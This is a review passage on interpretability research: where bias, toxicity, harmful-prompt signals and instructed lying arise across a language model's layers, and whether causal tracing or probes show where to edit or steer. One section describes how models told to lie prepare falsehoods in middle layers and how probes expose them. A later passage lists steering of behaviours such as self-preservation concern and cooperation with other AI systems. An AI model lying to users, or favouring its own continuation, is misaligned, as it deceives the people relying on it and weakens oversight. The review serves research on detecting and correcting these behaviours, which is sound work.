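In *I CAN DEBIAS*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that prevent biased answers. They gave three 32-layer chat models BBQ questions whose correct answer is "can't answer". For each social category, they compared ten questions that a model answered correctly with ten that it answered with a stereotype. They then selected neurons that responded consistently within each set of ten but differently between the two sets. A neuron here is one column of a query, key or value matrix. These matrices determine which tokens an attention head attends to and what information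 it passes on.

Switching off these neurons, less than 2% of each model's parameters, reduced accuracy from 71% to 5% in Mistral-7B, from 67% to 2% in Llama-3-8B and from 76% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Switching off random neurons distributed across the layers in the same way reduced accuracy by only about a tenth. Most of the selected neurons were in later layers.

The damage extended beyond bias, with scores on the other tests falling by about a third on average. Zhang and colleagues also describe the result as a biased-response rate above 95%, but that figure appears to be just the share of answers other than "can't answer". On BBQ, that share includes answers that go against the stereotype. They searched only the attention blocks, so the study cannot show whether MLP blocks play a similar part.

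Even so, if a model suppresses stereotypes in its later layers, the stereotypes must already be present there, so they may form in earlier layers. A careless edit to the later layers could weaken that suppression and make the model more biased.

### Harmful content

The results in earlier sections suggested that toxicity forms after the early layers. Lee and colleagues found toxic value vectors in layers 12 to 19 of 24, and Ermellino and colleagues separated toxic prompts best at layer 13 of 28. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) followed individual prompts through all the layers. At each layer, they computed the direction that best distinguishes harmful prompts from safe ones, then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

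In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the similarity for harmful prompts stayed near zero until about layer 8, then rose steadily through the middle layers and ended at about 0.4 or more, while for safe prompts it stayed flat or fluctuated around zero. Three other models of similar size showed the same pattern.

The depth depended on the kind of harm. Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which the similarity passed a set threshold. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, this was around layer 7. For social stereotypes it was around layer 19, and the later growth was less regular. They explain the steady rise for jailbreaks by saying that the purpose of such prompts becomes clear gradually, but that fits poorly with the early onset. The unusual format of many jailbreaks may make them recognizable sooner.

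They also built a detector from these measurements and tried it with different parts of the stack. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Layers used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third (1–10) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Middle third (11–21) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Late third (22–32) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| All, with random directions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

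The early third of the layers did only slightly better than random directions, but random directions did surprisingly well, so much of this task evidently requires no special direction for harm. A simple classifier on the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed the text, averaged 0.79 for Llama-3.1-8B over eight test sets, because many harmful prompts can be recognized by their words. A similarity near zero in layer 5 therefore does not mean that the layer lacks information about harm.

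The findings above concern how a model reads a prompt. Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, used mediation analysis to study what it writes in reply. They paired harmful prompts with harmless ones, such as a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with a request for one on making a book. While the model processed the harmful prompt, they replaced one layer's hidden states with those from the harmless prompt. They defined the indirect effect as how far this replacement moved the next-token probabilities towards those for the harmless prompt.

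In six models with 16 to 36 layers, the effect was close to zero in the middle layers, clearly positive in the late layers and negative in the final layer. The late effects came mostly from MLP blocks. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they reached about 0.15 out of a maximum of 2. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that early layers detect that a prompt is harmful, late MLP blocks produce the harmful content, and the final layer controls whether that content reaches the output.

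There are good reasons to doubt this account. If the researchers had replaced a layer's hidden states at every position, as they describe, the layers above would have received nothing from the harmful prompt. The output would have matched the harmless run exactly, and the effect would have been at its maximum in every layer. Some values are zero or below, so the experiment must have done something else. In the detailed example, the unaltered model's most likely first token after the bomb request is "calor", which begins neither a plausible tutorial nor a refusal. The paired prompts differ in topic as well as harmfulness, and a chat model often refuses the harmful one, so the measurement mixes producing harmful text with deciding to refuse.

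The other evidence still suggests that harmful content forms in the middle and late layers. But it comes mainly from probes and the contents of neurons, and Ganguli and Moraffah's experiment adds little causal support.

### Falsehood: mistaken beliefs and lies

A model can state a falsehood because it learned the wrong answer (loosely, a mistaken belief), or despite having the right answer available, for example because the prompt tells it to lie. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai et al., 2025) separates the two by asking each question twice. It measures hallucination as the probability of a wrong answer to a direct question, and lying as the probability of a wrong answer when the prompt gives a reason to lie. Some of its tests use only questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked directly but more than 90% of the time when told to lie, so ignorance cannot explain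 the false answers. The hallucination measure is cruder, because it combines wrong answers the model has learned with guesses about things it never learned.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as true or false. The prompt told the model to be honest, told it to be deceptive, or gave no such instruction. Without an instruction, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right about 97% of simple statements, and when told to deceive it was right about only 10%. (Mistral-7B largely ignored the instruction and was still right about 92%.)

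Long and colleagues then trained probes to predict the answer that the instruction called for. Under all three kinds of prompt, the probes were most accurate at about layer 14 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the correct information and that later layers switch the answer. The probes cannot establish this, because they were trained separately for each kind of prompt and the deceptive answer is the true one reversed. A probe could therefore predict the deceptive answer by detecting either the truth or the planned lie.

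They also compared sparse-autoencoder features under honest and deceptive instructions. In Llama, the two sets of features differed most in layers 10 to 16, which suggests that the instruction takes effect in the middle layers.

Huan and colleagues reached the same layers by intervening in the model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about such things as the capital of Australia. With the logit lens, they saw candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appear in intermediate layers before the answer had begun, at the formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. They then disabled parts of the model at these tokens:

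- Setting the outputs of MLP blocks to zero in roughly layers 1 to 15 often made the model tell the truth.
- The formatting tokens collected the subject of the question at around layer 10, and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12. Blocking either connection disrupted the lie.
- The last token before the answer read the result at around layer 13.

The same interventions did not show this pattern when the model answered honestly. From about layer 15 onward, the signal for lying was steady, and Huan and colleagues think those layers refine the lie. On this evidence, when the model is told to lie, it prepares the lie in its middle layers and carries it out in later ones. The early MLP blocks matter too, but they may only supply the facts that both true and false answers need.

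Mistaken beliefs and lies need different remedies. If the model has learned a wrong answer, a developer can correct the training data or use a tool such as MEMIT to correct the stored association. Meng and colleagues traced facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly to around layer 15 of 48, and the model probably recalls wrong answers in the same way.

When a model lies, the fact it has stored is correct, so editing that fact would make its honest answers wrong. It is better to target the components that replace the fact with a falsehood. In one model, setting 12 of the 1,024 attention heads to zero reduced lying to about the rate of hallucination. Activation steering at layers 10 to 15 of 32 raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the model was still prompted to lie.

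The distinction also matters for detection, because a probe for truth can expose a lie, where the hidden state and the output disagree, but not a mistaken belief, where they agree. Popular myths, the usual target of efforts against misinformation, could be either. The training data often contains both the myth and its correction, and a model may repeat the myth even though it could give the correct answer. These experiments tested explicit instructions to lie and, in one case, a simulated salesperson with a motive to mislead customers, so they do not establish how models come to repeat myths.

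### Why the methods point to different layers

A probe shows where information is easy to read, which may be well above the layer that computed it. If a probe's accuracy peaks at layer 14, the information could have been computed there or in any earlier layer. High accuracy in the first layers can be just as misleading, because the probe may only be detecting telltale words.

Mediation analysis shows that a component affects the output, but the component may only pass along information that formed elsewhere. The result depends on what researchers swap in. It also depends on which token they intervene at, as the two searches for gender-bias heads in GPT-2 Small illustrate. The method can also miss a head that contributes if another head carries the same information.

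To show that a concept originates in a layer, researchers would need evidence that the concept is absent from the layer's input, present in what the layer adds, and necessary for what the model later does with it. Guo and colleagues came closest by editing the layers where a model looks up an athlete's sport. None of the above studies of bias or harmful content meets all three conditions.

Current evidence for an early origin is strongest for factual associations, although in some models the relevant layers extend into the middle third. The gender associations of single words such as "nurse" plausibly form early too, at least in GPT-2, where they may be present as soon as the word enters the stack. Broader social stereotypes and toxicity appear to form in the middle of the stack or later, and instructed lying develops around layers 10 to 15 of 32. In most cases, removing these where they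 first form would therefore mean working after the early layers.

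## Whether locating a concept shows where to remove it

The argument for early removal assumes that the best place to remove a concept is where it forms. If that is wrong, developers could know exactly where every concept forms in a model and still not know which layer to change. Researchers have tested this assumption most thoroughly on facts, because they can locate a fact with a standard method, causal tracing, and rewrite it with tools such as ROME and MEMIT.

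### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing measures how much a hidden state contributes to an answer. To trace the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, researchers run the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researchers save every hidden state. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
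3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but overwrite the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved one. The remaining layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.462, for instance, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects, and the peaks suggest where the model retrieves the fact.

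Researchers can trace MLP blocks in the same way, by restoring a block's output instead of the whole hidden state. Restoring a single MLP usually has too little effect to measure, so they restore the MLPs in five or ten neighbouring layers together, which makes the location less precise. With a window of five layers, a peak at layer 6 could come from any of layers 4 to 8.

The third run restores information to a damaged computation, while an edit changes one that was working, so the best layer for restoring information may not be the best layer for editing.

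### Edits that work in the wrong layer

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and traced each one through the model's 28 MLP layers. They then used ROME to insert a false answer for each fact, trying nine layers from the first to the last. Each edit's score was the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

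Edits at layer 6 worked very slightly worse for facts with stronger tracing effects there (the correlation was −0.13), although they should have worked better if tracing were a good guide. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the range of layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet both methods can change facts reliably by editing layers within that range.

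Hase and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in edit success each factor explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the failure of edits at layer 28, the last layer tested. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain. Scores on reworded prompts are a fairer test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation, but tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points.

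The result also held for a second set of facts, for GPT-2 XL, and for a tracing method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect location to matter.

Hase and colleagues also tested erasure, in which the edit only lowers the probability of the correct answer, because removing a true answer differs somewhat from inserting a false one. Across four editing methods, tracing added at most 0.3 points to what the choice of layer explained. It helped most in an artificial task that closely copied causal tracing, where they fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name, but it added only about 3 points there.

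### How one layer can override another

This may be explained by the way each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add one unit in favour of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds eight units in favour of "Paris" outweighs their total of five, even though the later layers contribute the same as before. ROME accounts for whatever the later layers add because it adjusts its new vector until the whole model answers "Paris". In a real model, those layers also respond to the altered sum, so the edit may change their contributions too.

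Hase and colleagues state the hypothesis that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because swapping a model's layers badly damages the model, which suggests that information has to enter at the right point. They leave the question to later work.

An override may be enough to correct a wrong answer. It is less useful for removing knowledge, because the old association may still be in the weights. The scores in this experiment cannot distinguish an override from a removal, since both produce the same answer.

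They also cannot show that an edited layer is where the model held the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrated this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads across 32 layers. Wang and Veitch used probes to find the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Steering those heads made the model's answers to TruthfulQA more truthful, while steering 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

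The selected heads lost their advantage when the researchers improved the edits. They used pairs of true and false answers to train the best possible edit for a given set of heads, instead of taking a direction from average hidden states. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training the attention blocks throughout the model. When they edited single heads chosen at random, one head was enough in five of 24 cases, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The trained edits may only have learned the negative style of TruthfulQA's correct answers, which many parts of a model could probably produce.

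### Later tests of causal tracing

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the comparison on masked diffusion models, which fill in a row of blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and found the strongest MLP effects in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues had found them in roughly the same place in GPT-2 XL.

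They then applied MEMIT to four neighbouring layers at a time, moving up the stack. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly. Tracing effects and edit success were closely correlated in LLaDA (rank correlation 0.98) but diverged in Dream. Two other ways of locating facts agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is not just an artifact of causal tracing. Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit in each model by testing them.

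The 0.98 is consistent with the earlier result. It comes from comparing averages over many facts, with one set used for tracing and another for editing, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit that fact. Tracing could identify a generally useful region and still not help with individual facts.

Other recent results are mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits to models that process speech worked better where tracing effects were higher. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to a model that also handles images scored 75.0 on a test of how well they generalise when tracing chose the layers, against 70.9 for the last three layers. That shows an advantage over only one late-layer default. *Golden Layers and Where to Find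 Them* (2026) agrees with the critics and proposes choosing layers by their gradients, which measure how sensitive the result is to small changes in each layer.

### Tracing toxicity in GPT-2 XL

Toxicity is harder to trace than a fact because it has no subject and no single correct answer. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to GPT-2 XL. They selected about 1,300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that look harmless but tend to lead to toxic continuations. In each prompt, they added noise to the phrase that Perspective API rated most toxic, then looked for the layers where restoration brought back the first token of the toxic continuation.

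For most prompts, the effect was largest in the first six of the model's 48 layers. This is evidence that toxicity originates early, whereas Lee and colleagues found toxic value vectors from the middle layers upward in GPT-2 Medium. Part of the difference may come from the method, because intervening at the altered words tends to produce larger effects in early layers, as in the pronoun experiments by Vig and colleagues.

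Das and colleagues then used MEMIT to attach a new continuation to the provocative phrase, which in one version was a canned refusal to engage with provocative prompts. They compared editing the layers that tracing picked out with editing random layers from the whole model and random layers from the first 15.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.86% | 78.2 |
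| One random layer | 47.53% | 88.1 |
| One random layer from the first 15 | 54.10% | 91.9 |
| One traced layer | 56.24% | 88.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.61% | 106.1 |
| Several random layers from the first 15 | 37.37% | 133.0 |
| Several traced layers | 53.42% | 105.6 |

Editing several random layers removed more than half of the toxicity, while editing the traced layers removed less than a sixth, at almost the same perplexity. When the new continuation was the first word of a harmless reply, editing random layers again reduced toxicity more, to 45.78% compared with 57.40% for the traced layers, but perplexity was higher, at 129 compared with 99.

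Some of the advantage of random layers came from broken text, which is seldom toxic. In one sample, the edited model repeated the phrase "provocative prompts" from the canned refusal until the passage made no sense. When Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the coherence of a smaller set of continuations, random layers scored 2.73 and traced layers 3.29. Perplexity, which they calculated on the prompts, was almost the same for both.

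They also tried deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic token without supplying a replacement. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.25% of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102 and a coherence score of 3.82. Editing the same layers with the canned refusal did worse on all three measures, leaving 31.27% toxic.

This is the study's best result for tracing, but a modest one. Deletion in random layers from the first 15 left even less toxicity, 19.41%, though perplexity was higher at 126. The study gives no result for deletion in random layers from the whole stack, the layer choice that had reduced toxicity most in the editing tests. The 22.25% also cannot be compared with the 28.61% in the table, because the smaller set was evidently easier. Editing the traced layers left 53.42% of continuations toxic on the full set but only 31.27% on the smaller one.

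Tracing looks more useful in the abstract than in the tables. The abstract reports the fall from 62.86% to 28.61% right after describing toxic memories in the early layers, but omits that this figure came from editing random layers. It also says that guided deletion gives a better balance of toxicity and perplexity than editing random early layers. The two approaches differ in both method and layers, so the comparison cannot show how much tracing contributed.

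### Evidence that location does matter

Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing is a poor guide because it scores each part of the model by its effect on the final answer. This favours the parts that turn a fact into an answer over those that look the fact up. Consistent with this, causal tracing selected mostly later MLPs in Gemma-7B.

In one test, researchers trained models to forget the sport of every basketball player in their dataset. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport afterwards, depending on which parts of the models the researchers had trained. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

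| Parts trained | Original wording | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

After training guided by attribution patching, the models seemed to have lost the information being removed, but they could still answer correctly when the questions were multiple-choice. The removal held up much better across question formats when training targeted the lookup MLPs.

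Guo and colleagues had edited models to give athletes the wrong sport. To measure relearning, they retrained these models on the right sport for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the removed knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Probes showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the edits guided by causal tracing, which may explain the difference.

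This can be reconciled with the results on GPT-J. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changes the answer, and an override can do that at any of many layers. Guo and colleagues measured whether the old knowledge survives the edit, which one would expect to depend on location.

Their results are much stronger evidence against causal tracing than for lookup layers, though. Training the whole model left 19.6% in the multiple-choice test, not far from the 11.0% for lookup MLPs. In the relearning test, training the whole model, all MLPs or even randomly chosen MLPs was competitive with the lookup edits. On CounterFact, a more varied set of facts, models regained at most 7% accuracy whichever parts had been edited, so that test doesn't show which method works best.

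A cleaner test requires knowing beforehand where a model stores the knowledge. For *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues built two such models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on invented personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities, for 1,200 fictional people in six groups. Before training, they randomly assigned each group its own 5% of the eligible weights, and text about that group could change only those weights. Other text could change any weight.

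Boglioni and colleagues then tested existing unlearning methods. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers applied a simple unlearning method to the correct weights, it erased the details well and resisted those attacks.

This is strong evidence that knowing the true location helps. But existing methods failed to find that location, even though these models had a definite one. Ordinary training doesn't limit where a model stores a fact, so natural knowledge may be more spread out and harder to remove by targeting a location.

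### Does fact lookup happen early?

For the athletes, locating the concept did show where to remove it. Guo and colleagues placed the lookup stage in layers 2 to 7 of 28 in Gemma-7B, 2 to 8 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and 2 to 8 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, all within the first third of the model's layers.

But these layers were identified using one kind of fact with three possible answers. The researchers also left out attention heads that might take part in the lookup. They expected the facts in CounterFact to lie in different parts of the model, and ROME's best layer in GPT-2 XL was just past the first third of the model.

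The experiment also did not separate a layer's function from its depth. That would have required comparing lookup MLPs with other parts of the same early layers, or finding and editing facts that a model looks up in later layers. In the models built by Boglioni and colleagues, the correct weights were scattered through every layer except the last two, so removal succeeded without being limited to early layers. Together, the two studies support targeting the weights that hold the knowledge, whatever their depth.

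Toxicity and bias may have no lookup stage at all, so the success with athletes is more relevant to specific false claims.

### Choosing a layer with a probe

Developers who steer hidden states often choose a layer by how clearly it separates examples with a concept from examples without it. This takes much less compute than trying every layer, but it has the same weakness as tracing. Rumbelow (2026) found in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the layers that most clearly separated harmful from harmless prompts were not those where intervention had the most effect.

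In three models that handle several kinds of media, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that the best layers for steering were between 48 and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layers for probing ranged from 29% to the last layer. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering for gender in one model, but a correlation of 0.64 for age in another.

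Separation can still narrow the search for a layer to steer. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), steering at the layer with the clearest separation achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from steering at the best layer. Trying the three layers with the clearest separation raised this to 97%, with 15 test runs instead of 110.

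## Experiments that compare removal at different depths

Researchers don't need to know where a concept forms to find the best layer for removing it. They can apply the same removal at one layer after another and compare the results. In two of the main comparisons, both on toxicity, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *CogSteer*, got their best results from the middle layers of Llama2-7B, while Singh and colleagues got their best results from the last layer of Mistral-7B. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared layers for bias in *FairSteer*, and Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) did so for false answers in *TruthFlow*. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, covered seven other behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

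| Study | Concept | Model | Method | Layers tried | Best layer | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogSteer, by Wang and colleagues | Toxicity | Llama2-7B | Subtracting what a toxic copy of the model adds | Each of 32 | 16 of 32 | 24% better than the last layer | No perplexity in the main results |
| CogSteer, by Wang and colleagues | Toxicity | Mistral-7B | The same | Each of 32 | 23 and 32 of 32 | Slightly better than layer 15 | No perplexity in the main results |
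| Singh and colleagues | Toxicity | Mistral-7B | Projection removal | Each of 32, and 15 to 31 together | 32 of 32 | Toxicity from 50.39 to 31.39% | Perplexity from 7.71 to 9.19 |
| FairSteer, by Li and colleagues | Bias | Llama-3-8B | Steering when a detector predicts bias | Each of 32 | Between 13 and 15 of 32 | BBQ accuracy from 71.0 to 90.2% | MMLU accuracy from 68.37 to 68.34% |
| TruthFlow, by Wang and colleagues | Falsehood | Llama-3-8B | Steering with a new vector for each question | Five intermediate layers | 12 of 32 | True answers from 52.3 to 64.8% | None in informativeness, which rose from 91.7 to 94.4% |
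| Raj | Seven behaviours | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B | Steering | Each of 32 | 11 to 16 of 32 | Target answer 9 to 17 points more probable | Limit of 1, 3 or 5 points on three benchmarks |
| Raj | Seven behaviours | Qwen2.5-7B | Steering | Each of 28 | 17 to 19 of 28 | Target answer 8 points more probable | The same limits |

Middle layers give the best results in most of these comparisons, and early layers in none. But ranking depths by this count would be misleading, because the studies measure effects in different units, most chose the layer without considering side effects, and some methods suit certain depths better than others.

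### Two conflicting results on toxicity

In CogSteer, Wang and colleagues compared hidden states with records of people's eye movements as they read, and found the strongest correlation in the middle third of the layers. They inferred that the middle layers are the best place to steer. The inference is weak because eye movements have little to do with toxicity, but Wang and colleagues also tested the other layers.

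One method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic comments. While the original model writes, the method compares the two models' attention values at one layer, which are the information that attention collects from earlier tokens. It then subtracts the difference from the original model's values and rescales the result to their original length.

Each layer's score was the gap in toxicity between the version made toxic and the detoxified version. A layer can therefore score well because the toxic training worked especially well there, rather than because the detoxified model is cleaner. In GPT-2 Large, where early layers also scored well, Wang and colleagues suspect that toxic training changed those layers more and so left more to undo. A wide gap also does not show that the detoxified model is less toxic than the unaltered one, which is what a developer would want to know.

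The case for middle layers is weaker in the other two models. In GPT-2 Large, the best layer was 23 of 36, but it beat the last layer by only 2.9%. The paper's introduction reports an improvement of 13.45% over the last layer, but this is the average of 2.9% and 24% and leaves out Mistral-7B. In Mistral-7B, layers 23 and 32 beat the best middle layer by 0.14 on average. Wang and colleagues call this difference slight but do not give its unit. If it is measured on their toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, it would be large, because making Mistral toxic and detoxifying it produced scores only 0.16 apart (about 0.84 and 0.68).

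Singh and colleagues found the reverse pattern. They removed toxic directions at each layer of Mistral-7B in turn and averaged the results over all the removal strengths they tried. Removal in early and middle layers barely changed toxicity, and removal at layer 32 changed it most. To save computation, they generated only 10 tokens per prompt, so the comparison provides little evidence about toxicity that develops over a longer passage.

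A bigger problem is that the directions came from the final hidden state. For each toxic token, the calculation gives the token's row of the output matrix minus the average of all the rows, weighted by each token's current probability. The directions therefore represent toxic words as the output matrix does. Hidden states in layer 10 may represent toxicity differently, which is also why the logit lens can fail in middle layers.

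A fair comparison would have required new directions for each layer. Singh and colleagues describe only the final-layer calculation and mention no refitting. If they used the same directions at every layer, removal was unlikely to work in the early and middle layers. They conclude that these layers have a weak influence on harmful output, but poorly fitting directions would produce much the same result.

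The removal is also less selective than the word "direction" suggests. Singh and colleagues used 1,024 directions, a quarter of Mistral's 4,096 hidden dimensions. GPT-2 Medium's hidden state has only 1,024 dimensions, so 1,024 independent directions would cover the entire space. Subtracting a tenth of the whole hidden state, the strength they chose for that model, only shrinks it and leaves the ranking of the next tokens unchanged. Toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell only from 54.25% to 53.93%. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of small models, but the choice of 1,024 directions is a simpler explanation.

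### Removing a little at many layers

Singh and colleagues also spread the removal over layers 15 to 31 of Mistral-7B, using a smaller strength at each layer. Toxicity fell to 32.73%, with a perplexity of 8.49. Toxicity was 1.3 points higher than with removal at the last layer alone, but perplexity rose only about half as much. Intervening at the last layer only when a classifier predicted a toxic token reduced toxicity more than either method, to 28.60%, with a perplexity of 8.58.

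These figures do not show that removal at the last layer is better than removal across a spread of layers. Slightly stronger removal across the spread might have matched the last layer's toxicity at a lower perplexity. The paper is also inconsistent, since its table shows slightly lower toxicity with last-layer removal in Mistral, while its appendix states that spreading the removal reduced toxicity more.

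Singh and colleagues also compared last-layer removal with DETOX, an earlier method that finds a separate toxic subspace for each layer by comparing toxic with harmless text, then edits the model to project that subspace out. In GPT-2 Medium, DETOX cut toxicity from 54.3% to 24.5% while perplexity rose from 30.0 to 33.5, whereas last-layer removal had almost no effect, for the reason above. In GPT-J, last-layer removal was better on both measures, with toxicity of 36.2% against 42.3% for DETOX and perplexity of 15.3 against 16.0. In Mistral-7B, last-layer removal left less toxicity (31.4% against 34.8%) but raised perplexity slightly more.

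Using both methods in Mistral-7B reduced toxicity to 29.7% with a perplexity of 9.23, almost the same as with last-layer removal alone. So the layer-by-layer edit and the final projection each removed some toxicity that the other missed. A developer who can apply both does not have to choose one depth.

How a method calculates its change can also matter more than the depth at which it acts. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, steered every layer of Llama-3.2-3B and compared four ways of calculating the change. All four fit a linear rule for each number in the hidden state, mapping its typical values on toxic text to its typical values on harmless text. Two of them give more weight to the examples that most influence the model's tendency to write toxic text. The methods also differ in whether they fit the layers separately or together.

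A language model acting as judge rated 26.8% of the continuations toxic without steering. With the basic steering method, which treats all examples equally and fits each layer separately, 25.7% were toxic. Weighting the examples and fitting the layers together reduced this to 5.2% and lowered MMLU accuracy less. Both methods steered the same layers. A comparison of depths could therefore easily show a gap this large just because the directions were fitted well at one layer and badly at another.

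### Bias and false answers

FairSteer uses a linear probe to detect bias in the hidden state of the prompt's last token, and adds a steering vector only if the probe detects bias. Li and colleagues computed the vector from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts that were identical except for the answer, which was stereotyped in one and neutral in the other. To choose a layer, they steered at each in turn and measured accuracy on 2,200 BBQ questions. The best layer was between 13 and 15 in all six chat models, four with 32 layers and two with 40. In the 40-layer models, that range is near the boundary between the early and middle thirds.

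The BBQ results probably overstate how well FairSteer works. Li and colleagues trained the detector on examples drawn from all 58,492 BBQ questions, and also used BBQ to compute the vector, choose the layer and run the main test. On UNQOVER, another set of questions with too little information to answer, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 58.0%, so some of the benefit carries over to new questions in a similar format. On CrowS-Pairs, the preference for stereotyped sentences fell by at most 1.5 points in any of the six models. Intervening at these layers works well for getting models to choose "unknown" from a list, but there is little evidence that it reduces bias more generally.

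The detector accounts for much of the success. With it, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ was 90.2%, up from the unaltered model's 71.0%, but accuracy fell to 62.2% when Li and colleagues removed the detector and steered every prompt. Steering every prompt still cut the bias score on scenes without enough information from 13.6 to 0.7, but it probably pushed the model towards "unknown" even when the scene gave the answer. Because the full method steers only the prompts that the detector flags, its tiny loss on general knowledge tests is poor evidence that layers 13 to 15 are a harmless place to intervene.

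Two methods reduce bias by editing weights instead. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to calculate changes to part of a model's weights, using one training objective to reduce stereotypes and another to preserve ordinary language ability. In *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023) used causal tracing to find the parts of LLaMA models most prone to convey gender bias, then edited those parts. The edits reduced gender bias in generated text, in a test of pronoun interpretation and on StereoSet, with almost no loss of performance on other tasks.

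Both methods reduce measured bias with little apparent loss in performance. To show that the choice of layers also helps, one would need to make the same edits in other layers and compare the results at an equal loss in performance. This check matters because Das and colleagues found that MEMIT removed more toxicity when they edited random layers than traced ones.

To reduce false answers, TruthFlow trains a second network that reads the hidden state of a question and produces a correction vector for that question alone. Wang and colleagues chose this approach because the difference between a true and a false answer pointed in different directions for different questions. They tried the method at five intermediate layers of Llama-3-8B. Layer 12 worked best, raising a combined score for truth and informativeness from 48.0% to 61.2%. At the two worst layers, the score was about 44%, lower than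 with no intervention.

The result shows that a difference of a few layers can matter a lot, even among the middle layers, but it cannot be used to rank early, middle and late layers. The score for layer 12 is also identical to the main test score, so Wang and colleagues seem to have compared the layers on the test questions, which would exaggerate the best layer's advantage. When they applied TruthFlow to three other sets of questions, truthfulness rose by less than one point on each. Much of the original gain may therefore reflect the style of TruthfulQA's answers, and the best layer for that style may not be the best for removing misinformation.

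### Seven other behaviours

Raj made the most careful comparison, but did not test toxicity or social bias. The behaviours tested were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, willingness to accept correction, concern for self-preservation, preference for immediate rewards, and cooperation with other AI systems. Raj used pairs of answers to compute a separate direction for each behaviour at each layer.

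Raj first steered at every layer with strengths of 1 and −1, then tested the nine layers around the best one with eight strengths between −2 and 2. Raj chose the layer where steering could both increase and decrease the behaviour most, limited the strength according to the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks, then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

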